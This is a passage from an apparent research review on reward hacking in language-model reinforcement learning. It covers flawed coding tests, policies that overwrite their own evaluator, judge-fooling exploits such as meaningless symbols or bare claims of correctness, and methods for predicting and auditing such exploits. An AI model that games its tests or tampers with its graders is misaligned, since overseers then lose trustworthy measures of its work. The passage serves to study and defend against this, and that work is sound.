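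The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set, about 48% were wrong, and the rest failed because of faults in the tests. Yet on new problems, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75. The share of false positives didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs.

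A likely reason for the difference is that the policy can reuse a keyword on every question, while a wrong program usually passes the tests for only one problem. Zhang's result covers short training runs of small models, so it doesn't rule out learned exploitation in larger models.

### What the policy can read, change and share

A robot policy usually receives measurements such as joint angles and discovers flaws in its reward by trial and error. A language model can read about its grader in the prompt, which may include example tests or explain how the grading works. The model has probably also learned from its training data how tests usually work. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) presents a coding environment in which the prompt shows a few example tests and passing those is enough for full reward, so a policy can memorise the expected outputs without solving the general problem.

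An agent that writes and runs code may also be able to change the files that score it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy that could overwrite its evaluator eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts, and its accuracy on the real task was 1.2%. Better test cases wouldn't have helped, because the policy could replace them too. The remedy is to restrict access, as in the system of Tao and colleagues, where one agent writes the test and the agent that repairs the code can't modify it.

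A language-model policy often shares much of its training data with the model that wrote its reward function, or is the same model, whereas a robot policy that starts from random weights has nothing in common with that model. Tao and colleagues give the example of a function that fails on an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case may write both a fix and a test that cover only non-empty lists, so the wrong fix passes. Having a separate agent write the test helps, but both agents may still misunderstand the task in the same way.

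The evidence on shared errors is stronger for judges than for code. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models provided only about as much independent information as two. Model-written tests also depend on how a model interprets the task, so some overlap in their errors is likely, but its size can't be estimated from the figure for judges.

The quality of a test can also affect what a policy learns from it. Tao and colleagues trained an agent to revise its repairs after feedback from a test. The final success rate was 70.9% when models wrote the training tests and 72.6% when the tests came from the benchmark. In both cases, the full reward also required passing the benchmark's complete test suite, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when model-written tests alone determine the reward.

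### Which flaw will the policy find first?

A language model can produce some exploits before reinforcement learning begins. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict which flaw in a judge model a policy would exploit first. For each type of exploit, they calculated its *exposure*:

exposure = answers per training step × share that use the exploit × share of those the judge accepts

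With 256 answers per step, an exploit that appears in 4% of answers and succeeds 60% of the time is rewarded about 6.1 times per step. One that appears in 0.3% of answers and succeeds 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times. The first should spread sooner, even though the second is more likely to fool the judge when it appears.

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and a judge graded its answers to maths problems. The researchers studied 14 types of exploit, such as meaningless symbols or a claim to be correct with no working shown. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model used any of them, too few for an exploit to take over within 300 training steps. The researchers therefore mixed exploits into an earlier round of fine-tuning, with each type making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples.

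The researchers ran 36 main experiments with seven judges, and an exploit took hold in 12 of them. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two. In six further runs with two exploits mixed in, the one with higher exposure took hold first every time. In another four runs, the researchers blocked one exploit and recorded a prediction of which would take hold next, and they were right in three.

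Every takeover in the main experiments happened on hard problems. Few other answers pass on these problems, so a successful exploit has a larger advantage (1.7 to 2.0 early in training, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy problems).

The method covers only exploits that someone has already listed, and it predicts the first takeover but not later ones. Once one exploit dominates, another that the judge accepts more often can replace it.

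The reasoning could extend to code checks, because GRPO treats a reward the same way whatever produced it. Zhang tested a similar idea with the original programming tests, sampling 16 programs per problem before training and counting those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts closely tracked where false positives later earned reward (a rank correlation of 0.80). The false positives never spread, so this result shows that the counts can predict where false positives occur, but not that they can predict a takeover.

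### When will an exploit take over?

Deng and colleagues instead predict when exploitation begins. They deliberately designed loopholes into the tests for LeetCode problems. In one environment, the policy could supply its own version of the function that tests its answer. In the other, it only had to pass the visible example tests. They collected 325 training runs and defined *onset* as the first training step at which at least half of the answers were exploits.

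The initial rate of exploitation didn't determine onset. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem also mattered. The researchers' simulator, SimHack, therefore models the whole training run:

1. For each problem, it stores the probability that the policy will answer correctly, exploit the test, or do something else.
2. It draws a group of simulated answers from these probabilities.
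3. It updates the probabilities for every problem, using effects learned from earlier real runs. Rewarding an exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on others.
4. It repeats this for the planned number of steps, then runs the whole simulation again to get a range of onset times.

In the main test, the simulator learned from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the onset for eight training plans with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each plan. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onset was 0.85.

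Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to choose four orders for presenting the problems. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, and accuracy before onset was slightly higher. Starting with easy problems led to earlier onset than many of the alternatives, possibly because it leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct answers compete with exploits. That explanation fits what Lyu and colleagues found on hard problems, although they studied judges instead of tests.

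SimHack needs earlier runs on the same set of problems and a detector for the exploit, so it can't predict a flaw nobody knows about. The chosen orders also delay exploitation without removing the loophole, so they help most if training can stop before exploitation starts.

### Which answers deserve a stronger check?

Designers often have a stronger check that takes too many resources to run on every answer. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from those behind Auto MC-Reward and EvoRS) studies how to use a limited number of these checks. People designed both the weak and the strong checks in its experiments. The strong check examines only answers that passed the weak one, and the researchers assume its verdicts are correct.

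The effect of catching an exploit depends on the reward it then receives. In the LeetCode experiments, a pass earns 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. Suppose a group of 16 answers contains four exploits and 12 failures. If the exploits pass, the average reward is 1.25 and each exploit has an advantage of +2.25, before dividing by the standard deviation. If the strong check catches all four and reduces their reward to 0.5, every answer has the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the group. If they instead receive −2.5, the average falls to −0.25 and each exploit has an advantage of −2.25, so training pushes the policy away from the exploit as hard as it would have pushed towards it. In general, the reward for a caught exploit that produces this reversal is 2b − a, where a is the reward for passing and b the reward for failing.

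Li and colleagues first check all the passing answers in the groups with the fewest passes, then move on to groups with more until the budget runs out. They use this order because an exploit has a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group pass. In a group of 16, its advantage is 3.75 if it is the only answer to pass, but about 0.56 if 12 answers pass.

They prove that this order minimises the expected total advantage of exploits at a given moment in training, under these assumptions:

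- the method checks either all the passing answers in a group or none;
- it chooses groups only by their number of passes, apart from random choices;
- every caught exploit receives the same reward;
- the mix of exploits and correct answers in a group depends only on the number of passes and chance;
- the benefit per strong check is never negative and doesn't increase with the number of passes.

The proof is like packing a bag of limited size by taking the items with the most value per unit of space first. It covers a single update, not a whole training run.

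The researchers tested the method on Qwen3-4B, starting from a policy that already exploited the LeetCode tests in about a quarter of its answers. Each version of the method could check a third of the passing answers and trained the policy for 40 steps. The table shows how often the policy exploited the tests during the last ten steps.

| Answers that receive the strong check | Exploits, last ten steps |
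|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| Random individual answers | 45.6–55.8% |
| Random groups | 36.3–51.7% |
| Groups with the fewest passes | near 0% |

The ranges cover three seeds. Checking the groups with the fewest passes also used about half as many strong checks as the random methods did, because the budget shrinks as fewer answers pass. But with a budget of 10% instead of a third, exploits remained in 40% to 45% of answers. The method also failed when caught exploits received only the ordinary reward for failure.

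The sign of the exploits' total advantage at the start of training correctly predicted the outcome of 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which Li and colleagues had recorded the prediction in advance. But a more negative total didn't always mean a better method. One alternative with a more negative total left more exploitation after training (47.8%, compared with 31.3%).

Replacing the strong check with a model-written one would be risky, because a correct answer that the new check rejects receives the same penalty as an exploit. If the check rejects more than half of correct answers, a correct answer that it examines receives a lower reward on average than an ordinary failure. Six of the 19 models in the study by Yin and colleagues wrote checks that accepted fewer than half of valid solutions on average. The worst case is a check that rejects everything, because it would train the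 policy to avoid every answer that passes the weak check, including the correct ones. Running a known correct solution through the check before training would catch that fault.
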